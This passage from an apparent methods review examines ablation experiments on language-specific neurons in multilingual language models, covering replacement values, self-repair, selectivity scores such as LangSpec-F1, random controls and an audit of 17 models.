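A shift of this kind can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the intervention adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and the layer's output doesn't change, however long $v$ is. But the shift can also activate a pathway that the model otherwise never uses. In the circle example, suppose a later unit fires only when both neurons are above 0.9. No point inside the circle meets that condition, so the unit is normally silent, but it fires at (1, 1).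 If the unit disrupts the model's Persian, the experimenter will attribute the damage to the missing neurons. The unit could also produce the behaviour the experimenter expected, which would appear to confirm the hypothesis.

The size of the shift doesn't show whether it is harmful, because a large shift may be harmless and a small one may not. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points to a more basic obstacle, that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason. Grant and colleagues reduce the problem for learned interventions by adding a training penalty for leaving the natural distribution. Replacing an activation with a fixed constant involves no training, so the penalty can't be applied. The experimenter can instead repeat the ablation with several replacement values. These disturb the network in different ways, so damage that appears with all of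 them is less likely to be a side effect of one.

### The founding experiment

Tang and colleagues ablated neurons by zeroing them throughout. They ablated each language's LAPE neurons in LLaMA-2 7B and measured perplexity in every language on a million tokens of Wikipedia text from after September 2022, which the models could not have trained on. The large increases were mostly in the language whose neurons were ablated, and they describe the effects on other languages as negligible. LAPE gave a similar pattern in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. They also tested two other selection methods, one that picks neurons active on more than 95% of tokens and one based on weights that change little during training on one or two languages but a lot during training on the others. Neither showed this pattern clearly.

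They also tested how well LLaMA-2 70B writes. The model answered open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. Without ablation, the scores ranged from 2.86 for Japanese to 4.30 for Chinese. This table shows how far each score fell:

| Ablated set | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
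| French | 0.61 | 1.69 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Indonesian | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 0.06 |
| Japanese | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.02 |

Each language's score fell most when its own neurons were ablated. However, ablating a language's neurons did not always hurt that language most. Ablating the Spanish neurons hurt French slightly more than Spanish, and ablating the Vietnamese neurons hurt French and Spanish slightly more than Vietnamese. These differences are too small to trust, since ablating random neurons moved the scores by up to 0.26 in either direction, but the scores still do not establish a double dissociation between French and Spanish. On average, the score fell by 1.39 in the ablated language and by a substantial 0.63 in the others.

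One possible reason for the contrast with perplexity is that errors accumulate when a model generates text. Each wrong word becomes part of the text the model continues from, whereas a perplexity test always supplies the correct earlier tokens. The two tests also used models of different sizes.

The Chinese and Japanese sets share about a quarter of their neurons, and ablating either set lowered the model's score in the other language. Ablating the Japanese neurons lowered the Chinese score by 1.09, more than ablating any other set except the Chinese one. Ablating the Chinese neurons lowered the Japanese score by 0.55, while no other language's set lowered it by more than 0.30. In one example, Tang and colleagues switched off the Chinese neurons and asked the model in Simplified Chinese to describe reaching the top of Everest. It replied in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and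 English.

### Ablation by layer and module

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, studied where in the network a language's neurons have their effect. They counted any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention, and estimated how much the layer's output would change without it. They assigned a neuron to a language if that change exceeded a threshold on every document in the language.

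Ablating these neurons, about 0.13% of the total, almost eliminated the models' ability to summarise news articles. Averaged over French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, the summary score fell from 26.6 to 0.37 in Vicuna 7B and from 25.8 to 0.21 in Mistral 7B. Ablating the same number of random neurons changed the score by 0.1. But the selection rule doesn't compare languages, so it would also select neurons that the model needs for all text. The scores were measured only in the language whose neurons were ablated, so they show that the neurons matter for that language but not whether they are specific to it.

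The later experiments do compare languages. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model first converts a question into an internal form close to English, then solves it, and finally returns to the original language. They expect attention to do the reasoning in the middle stage and the feed-forward layers to supply facts. To test this, they ablated language-specific neurons in one part of the network at a time and recorded the change in score for English and for the average of five other languages:

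| Task | Part ablated | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, others | Mistral, English | Mistral, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | First stage | −0.5 | −7.9 | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| Reading | Middle stage | −15.9 | −15.3 | −3.9 | −8.7 |
| Reading | Final stage | −0.4 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Mathematics | Middle stage | −13.2 | −9.8 | −7.8 | −7.9 |
| Mathematics | All but middle attention | −1.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −8.0 |
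| Knowledge | Middle feed-forward | −0.3 | −2.0 | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| Knowledge | Middle attention | −24.1 | −9.2 | −10.1 | −8.6 |
| Summarising | Final stage | 0.0 | −1.1 | +0.3 | −1.5 |

The reading results give the clearest support. Damaging the first stage barely affects English scores but lowers scores in the other languages by seven or eight points, as one would expect if those layers convert other languages into a shared form. However, Zhao and colleagues set the boundaries between stages using the Chinese version of the same reading benchmark, so this test is not fully independent.

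The evidence for the final stage is weaker. Ablating it lowered Vicuna's summarising score by 1.1 points, about the same as the drop in its reading score, although the two tasks use different scales. Zhao and colleagues did not test summarising with the first stage ablated, so they did not show a double dissociation between understanding and generating. The drop was also far smaller than in the earlier summarising test, where performance collapsed almost completely. One difference is that this ablation spared the neurons associated with English.

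### Gibberish and the wrong language

A score measures how much worse the model became, but the output can show which ability it lost. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* uses the output to distinguish two proposed functions. Type-1 neurons, in layers 1 to 20, are meant to move the model's internal state from a language's own region to one that languages share. Type-2 neurons, in layers 21 to 32, are meant to move it back.

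To find these neurons, the researchers averaged the internal states for each language to get the centre of its region. For the centre of the shared region, they averaged the states for English sentences and their translations. They then scored each neuron by how much closer its contribution alone, $z_j$ times its output vector, brought the state to the relevant centre. For each language and neuron type, they zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 0.2% of the total.

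LLaMA3-8B produced gibberish in every language when the Type-1 neurons were off. With the Type-2 neurons off, it often produced gibberish too, but sometimes gave a coherent, relevant answer in another language. Mistral 7B and Aya expanse 8B also switched languages in some answers, for example from Italian to English or from Japanese to Chinese. Gibberish could result from damage almost anywhere in the model, but a relevant answer in the wrong language means that the model could still process the question and work out a reply, and had lost only the ability to express it in the right language.

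The evidence is informal, since the researchers judged 50 texts per language themselves and relied on machine translation for Dutch, Korean and Italian. The results also differed between models. With their Type-1 neurons switched off, Mistral mostly repeated itself or stopped early, while Aya stayed largely coherent.

They also compared each language's average internal state before and after ablation using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Ablating Type-1 neurons left the similarity between 0.82 and 0.96 in Mistral and Aya. In LLaMA3-8B it fell to between −0.19 and 0.09, so the new state was close to perpendicular to the old one. LLaMA3-8B may therefore have produced gibberish because zeroing the neurons pushed it into a state it never normally enters, rather than because it lost the particular ability the hypothesis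 assigns to Type-1 neurons.

The same measurements give better evidence that Type-2 neurons are tied to particular languages. In all three models and all four languages, ablating a language's own Type-2 neurons shifted that language's average state more than ablating any other language's Type-2 neurons did. Ablating one language's Type-1 neurons had much the same effect as ablating another's, which fits the idea that these neurons serve a shared function.

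### Values from an alternative input

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one detail but have different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. While the model processed the first prompt, they replaced the chosen neurons' activations with their values from the second. The 46 tasks cover formal, physical and social reasoning, as well as language, by which they mean grammar and word meaning, not separate languages.

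They also found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task, ablated them, and tested the models only on the other tasks. Across six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks of the same kind and by 2.5 points on tasks of a different kind. For example, neurons selected on one grammar task also mattered for other grammar tasks. This is stronger evidence of a general function than a drop on the original task, because that drop could come from neurons that respond to the task's particular wording.

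In one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, they compared this replacement with zero and the mean:

| Kind of task | Alternative input | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The figures are falls in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks of the same kind. All three methods caused more damage within a kind of task than across kinds, but within a kind, the alternative input caused two to eight times as much damage as the others. Han and colleagues expected this, since the inserted value points to the wrong answer. Strict ablation only removes information, while this method also supplies some. A large effect therefore shows that the model uses the neurons to choose between the two answers, but overstates how much accuracy it would lose without them.

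The method is also harder to apply to languages. Han and colleagues kept only pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens, so that each activation value has a clear counterpart. A Persian sentence and its Danish translation usually differ in both length and word order, and a given Persian token may have no Danish counterpart. Averaging over many sentences avoids this problem.

### How the network compensates

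Suppose neurons A and B both detect Persian, each with an activation of 1 on Persian text, and a later unit computes $\min(1, A + B)$. When both neurons are active, the sum is 2 and the unit outputs 1. If either one is set to zero, the sum is 1 and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if both are set to zero. An experimenter who ablated them one at a time would see no effect from either, although the model needs at least one of them.

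If neuron B can take over when neuron A is ablated, ablating a whole set of neurons helps when the set includes both. But a method that selects neurons specific to one language may leave out the backup. For instance, if both neurons fire on Persian but B also fires on Arabic, LAPE may select only A. Ablating the Persian set would then do nothing, because B remains.

A backup may also be inactive until another neuron is switched off. Suppose B's activation is $1 - A$. It stays at zero as long as A works, so a recording would not link B to Persian. When the experimenter zeroes A, B rises to 1 and takes over. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports it during factual recall, where ablating one attention layer made another contribute more to the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the search to single attention heads (the parallel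 units within an attention layer) and to text from across the training data. It finds self-repair in many later layers of different models, but it is imperfect and noisy, and its strength varies from head to head.

It seems odd that a model would learn to repair damage it never experiences during training. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation that doesn't require this. They argue that the later component is already working against the first one before the ablation, and that removing the first ends this opposition. Suppose an early neuron contributes 1.0 to the correct answer and a later neuron that reads its signal contributes −0.4, for a total of 0.6. Zeroing the early neuron removes both contributions, so the total falls by 0.6 instead of 1.0. The later neuron appears to make up 0.4 of the loss because it stops subtracting that amount.

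They tested this on four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these core neurons in steps between their value on a statement and their value on its opposite, along a scale they call the dose:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $v$ is the value they insert, $m$ is the midpoint between the two natural values, and $\Delta$ is the opposite statement's value minus the original one. The dose is 1 at the original value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the opposite statement's value. They found that the contribution of a later unit $r$ is close to a straight line:

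$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons. If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit works against them, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Of 81 later units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The proportion may be lower among other units, because the researchers chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words for true and false.

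The straight line is evidence against a backup that switches on only when the signal is lost, since the response of such a unit would stay flat and then rise. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. A single ablation gives only one point, so it can't show whether the response follows a straight line or stays flat and then rises. The researchers also found the straight-line pattern in most of the attention heads they could test in GPT-2 Small, on a different task. They did not test language neurons, so their results don't show how much a model compensates for losing those.

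The usual replacement values can be far apart when expressed as doses. For the neuron that averages 2.0 on Persian and 1.2 elsewhere, $m$ is 1.6 and $\Delta$ is −0.8. Mean-patching is a dose of −1, because it sets the neuron to 1.2, its average on other languages. Zeroing is a dose of −4, far outside the range from −1 to 1 in which Ahmad and colleagues found straight lines. A dose of 0, which favours neither Persian nor the other languages, would require setting the neuron to 1.6.

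### What a null result can show

An ablation that does no damage shows only that the model can predict the tested text equally well with those neurons fixed at the chosen value and everything else intact. Zeroing the English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B did almost no damage, so the model can predict English without any variation in their activations. But mean-patching them did do damage, which shows that the activations still need to stay near zero. Whether the neurons are "necessary for English" therefore depends on whether the experimenter means that their activations must vary or that they must stay near zero.

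A null result also can't show that the intact model makes no use of the neurons. It may use them and have a backup, or the loss of their contribution may coincide with the loss of an opposing one. To look for a backup, the experimenter can ablate two sets separately and then together. With $D$ for the damage, the quantity to check is

$$D(A \text{ and } B) - D(A) - D(B)$$

In the example with $\min(1, A+B)$, this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and the positive value indicates redundancy that the separate ablations missed. A value of zero rules out redundancy between those two sets, but a third set could still back up either one. Models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so there are too many combinations to test them all.

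The measurement also has to be precise enough to detect the damage. Random ablations moved the GPT-4 scores for LLaMA-2 70B by up to 0.26, so a real loss of 0.2 could easily go unnoticed. A researcher who reports no effect should therefore give the smallest effect the test could have detected, and confirm that the same procedure finds damage from a set of neurons already known to cause it when ablated. If there is then still no detectable effect with several replacement values, including the mean on other languages, that is good evidence that the model can do without the tested neurons on that kind of text. They may still carry information about the language that the model doesn't need.

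## Judging whether the damage is specific

An experimenter who ablates one language's neurons at a time, and tests the model on every language each time, ends up with a matrix. Each row is an ablated set, each column is a test language, and the diagonal holds the on-target damage. Le and Li provide a small example. They selected English, Chinese and Vietnamese neurons in LLaMA2-7B with their method, CRANE, and then zeroed the same neurons in the chat version of the model. The cells show how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, on one multiple-choice benchmark per language:

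| Ablated set | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.1 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Chinese | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Vietnamese | 2.9 | 2.2 | 12.0 |

Each row shows the effect of ablating one set of neurons, and each column shows how one language responds to the different ablations. Ablating the Vietnamese set lowers the Vietnamese score by 12.0 points and the others by at most 2.9. Part of that 12.0-point drop probably reflects general fragility in Vietnamese rather than specific damage, because the Vietnamese score drops most in every row, even when the English or Chinese neurons are ablated. The benchmarks may also differ in sensitivity, since the Vietnamese one tests reading while the other two test school and professional knowledge.

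For Vietnamese and English, the two differences add up to (12.0 − 2.9) + (3.1 − 7.0) = 5.2. As in the Persian and Danish example, the sum is positive but there is no double dissociation, because ablating the English neurons damages Vietnamese more than English.

### Ratios and differences

Researchers usually condense the matrix into a single selectivity score. With $D_{\text{on}}$ for the on-target damage and $D_{\text{off}}$ for the average damage to the other languages, the two common versions are

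$$\text{ratio} = \frac{D_{\text{on}}}{D_{\text{off}}}, \qquad \text{difference} = D_{\text{on}} - D_{\text{off}}$$

They can rank the same neurons differently. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* gives the damage in nats for neurons that only LAPE selected, that only the new method selected, and that both selected. The differences here are calculated from its rounded figures:

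| Neurons selected by | On-target damage | Off-target damage | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE only | 0.103 | 0.021 | 4.95 | 0.082 |
| Both | 0.265 | 0.001 | 203 | 0.264 |
| Distribution-aware only | 0.295 | 0.004 | 75 | 0.291 |

The neurons that both methods selected are 41 times as selective as those that only LAPE selected when selectivity is measured as the ratio of on-target to off-target damage, but about three times as selective when it is measured as the difference. By the difference, the neurons in the bottom row are slightly more selective still. Most of the gap between the two ratios comes from off-target damage, which is about one-sixteenth as high for the neurons that both methods selected as for those that only LAPE selected, while on-target damage is 2.6 times as high.

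When off-target damage is this close to zero, tiny changes in it change the ratio a lot. A ratio of 203 implies off-target damage of about 0.0013 nats. On FLORES+, the second test set, the same neurons had a ratio of 461, which implies about 0.0009 nats. If the off-target damage had stayed at 0.0013 nats, the ratio would have been about 300. A change of 0.0004 nats alters perplexity by 0.04%, which is too little to matter for any use of the model.

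Ablation sometimes slightly improves performance on the other languages, which makes the ratio negative and meaningless. Mean-patching often makes the denominator small, because the replacement value is close to the neurons' average activation on those languages.

The difference stays stable when damage is near zero, but it doesn't show the overall level of damage. A set that raises NLL by 2.0 on its own language and 1.7 on the others has a difference of 0.3, and so does a set that raises NLL by 0.3 on its own language and 0 on the others. Both scores also average over the other languages. If ablating a Chinese set raises NLL by 0.6 nats on Japanese and doesn't harm five other languages, the off-target average is only 0.1. Whichever score researchers choose, readers therefore also need the on-target damage, the off-target damage and the damage to the worst-hit other language.

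### CRANE and LangSpec-F1

CRANE's own score, LangSpec-F1, uses the worst-hit other language. Let $\Delta_t$ be the fall in the target language's score, $\Delta_o$ the largest fall in any other language, and $S_t$ the target score before ablation. Improvements count as zero. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the definition is

$$P = \frac{\Delta_t}{\Delta_t + \Delta_o}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta_t}{S_t}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

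$P$ is high when the damage is mostly on target, and $R$ is high when the target language loses much of its score. Both lie between 0 and 1, so a tiny denominator can't produce a score in the hundreds. In the base version of LLaMA2-7B, ablating CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 14.9 points, from 37.2% to 22.3%, and English accuracy by 10.6 points. This gives $P = 0.58$, $R = 0.40$ and $F_1 = 0.47$.

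To select the neurons, Le and Li trace the model's output backwards through the layers, dividing it among the neurons so that the total stays the same. This gives each neuron a relevance value for each text. They compute the kurtosis of these values within each language. Kurtosis is high when a neuron's relevance is close to its average on most texts and extreme on a few. CRANE favours neurons with high kurtosis in the target language compared with the others, so it could miss a neuron that contributes about equally to every Vietnamese text.

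They compared CRANE with LAPE and with random sets of the same size:

| Target language | LAPE | CRANE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.001 | 0.333 | 0.127 |
| Chinese | 0.034 | 0.078 | 0.153 |
| Vietnamese | 0.000 | 0.475 | 0.060 |

CRANE scored higher than LAPE in all three languages. For Chinese, randomly selected neurons scored about twice as high as CRANE's, although Le and Li write that CRANE scored consistently higher than random selection. Random neurons also scored higher than LAPE's in every language, because ablating LAPE's neurons changed no benchmark by more than 1.2 points.

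A high LangSpec-F1 doesn't guarantee specificity. If the target and another language lose the same number of points, $P$ is still 0.5, and a large enough loss can still produce a high score by raising $R$. All three benchmarks offer four answers per question, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. If an ablation damaged the model so badly that it could only guess, English would lose 20.8 points, Vietnamese 12.2 and Chinese 9.7. The ablated set would then score 0.53 if it were labelled as English neurons, higher than anything in the table.

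The guessing level also changes how the individual results look. Ablating CRANE's English neurons lowered the model's score by 11.0 points in English and 9.1 in Vietnamese. But the model started further above guessing in English, so it lost 53% of its margin above guessing in English and 75% in Vietnamese. The Vietnamese neurons still look selective after this correction, because ablating them removed the whole margin in Vietnamese and about half of it in English.

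In a second test, GPT-4o scored the base model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. Ablating the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by only 0.2 and the English score by 1.1, although the Vietnamese score started at 1.9 and had little room to fall. Ablating the Chinese neurons, which had seemed unselective on multiple choice, lowered the Chinese score most. How specific a set of neurons appears can therefore depend on the test as much as on the neurons.

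### Random controls from weak to strong

The simplest control is to ablate the same number of neurons, chosen at random from the whole model. Namazifard and Galke found that this had a negligible effect on perplexity, and took it as further evidence that the roles of their language and culture neurons were not due to chance.

Random neurons are a weak control, however. Most gates are closed on any given token, so zeroing a random neuron often changes almost nothing. Few neurons matter much. Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying its product activation by the gradient and squaring the result, so that positive and negative effects wouldn't cancel. In a typical layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% of neurons, which they call supernodes, accounted for 58.7% of the total importance. When they removed half of the neurons in the model's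 feed-forward layers, including the supernodes, perplexity rose from 6.2 to more than 800,000. It rose far less when they removed the same number of neurons but kept the supernodes.

The most important neuron in a typical layer scored about 2,600 times the layer's average. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so it has 32 such neurons among about 459,000. A random set of 200 neurons has a 1.4% chance of including any of them. An experimenter who averages over three random sets will very likely not see what happens when one is ablated.

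If ablating a set of neurons does more damage than ablating random ones, the set is important, but not necessarily specific to a language. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, zeroed the 3% of LLaMA-2's weights that mattered most across six languages. In one of the two model sizes they tested, perplexity on Arabic rose from 6.8 to about 127,000, compared with 7.9 after they zeroed random weights. The same weights were essential for all 30 languages in the study, but they could have been mistaken for an Arabic region if only Arabic had been tested.

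A better control ablates random neurons but takes as many from each layer as the selected set does. More than half of the distribution-aware language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are in the last four of its 32 layers, where a uniform random draw would place an eighth. Cherilyn and Safaai found importance most concentrated in the early and late layers, so damage there may differ from damage in the middle regardless of what the neurons do. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) uses a layer-matched control for neurons linked to grammatical categories such as nouns and verbs. Ablating 5,228 selected neurons changed the category of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons in each layer.

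Even with layer matching, the control may consist mostly of neurons with low activation. To prevent this, the experimenter can match each selected neuron with a random one from the same layer that has a similar average absolute activation on the target language. This works well for zeroing, which changes a neuron by the size of its activation. It may not be enough for mean-patching, because equally active neurons can change by different amounts. A neuron that averages 2.0 on Persian and 1.2 elsewhere changes by 0.8 on average, while a control neuron that averages 2.0 in every language has an average change of zero. The strictest control therefore matches the size of the change.

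However the random neurons are matched to the targeted ones, the experimenter should compare the two ablations on the same sentences. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) does this with a paired t-test on 100 examples. For each sentence, the test subtracts the damage caused by the random ablation from the damage caused by the targeted one, so that differences in sentence difficulty don't add noise to the comparison.

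### Matching the size of the change

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* includes such a control because its method selects the neurons whose activations differ most between languages. Mean-patching changes those activations the most, so the size of the change alone could cause the damage.

For each selected neuron $j$ and target language $k$, the researchers measured the displacement in standard deviations:

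$$d_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{other}} - \mu_j^{k}}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $\mu_j^k$ is neuron $j$'s average on the target language, $\mu_j^{\text{other}}$ is its average on the others, and $\sigma_j$ is its standard deviation over all languages combined. They paired neuron $j$ with a random neuron $i$ from the same layer that neither their method nor LAPE had selected, and moved neuron $i$ from $\mu_i^k$ to $\mu_i^k + d_j\sigma_i$. The displacements averaged between 1.6 and 2.2 standard deviations, depending on the language.

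In Llama-3.1-8B, displacing random neurons raised NLL on the target language by 0.013 on average over three draws, compared with 1.198 for the language neurons. The gap was widest for Vietnamese (1.662 for language neurons against 0.007 for random ones). Excluding Chinese, which had 27 neurons, it was narrowest for Indonesian (0.605 against 0.028). Halving the displacement of the random neurons reduced the average increase to 0.006. In SmolLM3-3B, the figures were 0.010 for the random neurons and 1.395 for the language neurons.

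The random neurons also showed no language preference, with damage of 0.013 on the other languages too. A random neuron has a similar average activation in every language, so setting it to a fixed value changes it by about the same amount everywhere. Doing the same to a French neuron changes it a lot on French text and hardly at all on Indonesian text. The two sets would therefore tend to differ in language preference even if their neurons were equally important, which makes the comparison less informative.

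The hundredfold gap in on-target damage is the stronger result, but displacements that are equal in standard deviations can differ in absolute size. The French neurons average 1.13 on French and −0.03 elsewhere, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.55. A random neuron with a standard deviation of 0.1 would therefore move by about 0.2 when a French neuron moves by 1.2. An even stricter control would match how far each ablation shifts the token's vector, which also depends on the up value and the output weights.

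The researchers then tested whether the damage from the language neurons extends to tasks. They used Belebele, a reading test with 900 multiple-choice questions per language, and MGSM, with 250 mathematics problems per language. These are the falls in accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

| Neurons ablated | Belebele, target | Belebele, others | MGSM, target | MGSM, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
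| LAPE | 2.75 | 0.07 | 6.96 | 0.88 |
| Distribution-aware | 4.94 | −0.02 | 9.44 | 0.18 |

The model lost 4.94 points, about 22% of its margin above guessing. This is the net result of 612 answers that went from right to wrong and 301 that went from wrong to right, out of 6,300 Belebele questions in the seven target languages. If both kinds of change were equally common, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 4 in 10²⁵ by McNemar's test. On the other languages, 153 answers got worse and 161 got better, which is consistent with no effect.

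Some results differ from the averages. Ablating the 27 Chinese neurons changed neither task much, in line with their small effect on NLL. On Japanese mathematics, ablating LAPE's 871 neurons lowered accuracy by 23.6 points, while ablating the new method's 247 lowered it by 15.2. The researchers ran the displacement-matched control only on NLL, so the task results don't show how much ablating random neurons would have lowered accuracy.

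### An audit of 17 models

Most of these results come from a few models. Wu and colleagues ran the same lesion test on 17 open-weight models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, in an audit mainly about steering. They wrote 44 sentences in Chinese and English with the same meanings, used 32 to select neurons by gradient times activation, and kept 12 for testing. They then zeroed the top-ranked neurons and compared the rise in loss with the rise from zeroing an equal number of random neurons.

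Selectivity in the audit is a difference. For Chinese, it is how much more the ablation raises loss on Chinese than on English, and for English the reverse. The interaction is the sum of the two. Asterisks mark English values whose 95% confidence interval lies above zero:

| Model | Chinese selectivity | English selectivity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.3 | 0.7* | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 |
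| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.2 | −1.5 | 6.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 9.1 | 0.2 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | −0.7 | 9.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.8 | 1.1* | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.9 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.6 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Phi-4 | 4.6 | −0.7 | 3.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7.5 | −1.0 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.1 | 0.3* | 7.4 |
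| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.7* | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.8 | −4.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.3 | 0.5* | 2.8 |

Chinese selectivity was significantly positive in all 17 models, but English selectivity was in only five, so only those five show a double dissociation. In seven models, ablating the English neurons hurt Chinese more than English on average, by 4.2 in Llama-3.1-70B. The interaction was still positive in those seven because ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English by an even wider margin. The table therefore doesn't support Wu and colleagues' view that the significant interaction in all 17 models means ablation hurts the targeted language more in every model.

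Fragility may explain part of the pattern. All seven Qwen models have lower Chinese selectivity than any of the other ten. Alibaba trained the Qwen models heavily on Chinese, so Chinese may be harder to damage in them, or may share more neurons with English.

The choice of selector also mattered. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on nine of the models, ranking neurons by how much their activation differed between the two languages. English selectivity became significant in seven of the nine, and Chinese selectivity also held in seven, failing in two Qwen models. They describe the asymmetry as reversed, though by these counts it disappeared. Either way, the finding that Chinese neurons can be localised and English neurons cannot depends as much on using gradient times activation to select neurons as on the models themselves.

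The audit could also have missed English neurons, because gradient times activation and zeroing both overlook neurons whose activations are close to zero on English text. Llama-3.1-8B has many such neurons. Wu and colleagues recommend repeating the lesions with mean ablation and more text.

The test set has only twelve sentences. The confidence intervals come from resampling those sentences, so they don't show whether selecting neurons with another 32 sentences would have given the same ones. For the interaction, the researchers combined the two intervals as if the Chinese and English estimates were independent, although both come from the same test sentences. The Chinese result did hold when they varied the share of ablated neurons from 0.05% to 1%.

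The amount of damage in the audit is a reason for caution. Ablating the Chinese neurons in Llama-3.1-8B raised the average surprise by 10.7 nats on one Chinese sentence and by 0.5 nats on an English one. A uniform guess over the roughly 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would produce a surprise of 11.8 nats, so the ablated model did worse than that on the Chinese sentence unless the intact model averaged below 1.1 nats. A model that had only lost its knowledge of Chinese should do no worse than a uniform guess, so the ablation probably also made the model assign high probability to wrong tokens.

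### General damage

An ablation that severely disrupts the model can produce almost any pattern, including one that looks specific. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem when ablating weights in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They used the internal states of six language models to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Zeroing the 1% of weights most important across all three languages reduced the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity by 60%.

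The same lesion raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far worse than a uniform guess, whose perplexity would equal the vocabulary size of about 152,000. The predictions may therefore have failed because the lesioned weights held something the brain also uses, or because the whole model had stopped working. Cui and colleagues also zeroed random weights, but they acknowledge that this doesn't fully resolve the question. They propose two further controls that they did not run, and both would suit language neurons equally well.

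In a dose–response test, the experimenter increases the ablation in steps and records the damage at each. If the Persian neurons are specific, low doses should damage Persian and leave Danish unharmed. Very high doses may make all languages collapse and erase the difference between them, so a single large ablation can hide specificity as well as falsely suggest it. The distribution-aware study ran its half-displacement test only on random neurons, so it doesn't show how the damage from ablating language neurons grows with the dose.

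Performance may not decline smoothly as more units are removed. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France while zeroing its most critical units one at a time. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one unit gone, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three. Someone who stopped at two would have expected a much gentler decline.

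The other proposal is to match overall performance, which for languages directly tests whether fragility explains the damage. Suppose ablating the Persian neurons raises NLL by 1.2 on Persian and 0.1 on Danish. The experimenter ablates more and more random neurons until they also raise Persian NLL by 1.2, then measures Danish NLL. If Danish NLL has risen by 0.9, ablating the Persian neurons causes much more specific damage than random ablation of the same severity. If it has risen by only 0.1, Persian is simply fragile, and almost any ablation would have given the same result. Random sets that raise NLL by 0.013 do too little damage to settle this, however well they match in other respects.

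### One unit that every language needs

General damage can come from a single neuron in the selected set. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a few entries in the token vectors of LLaMA2 models that are far larger than the rest and hardly change from text to text. Setting these entries to zero raised perplexity enormously, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference. The model depends on these values being present, even though they carry little information about the input.

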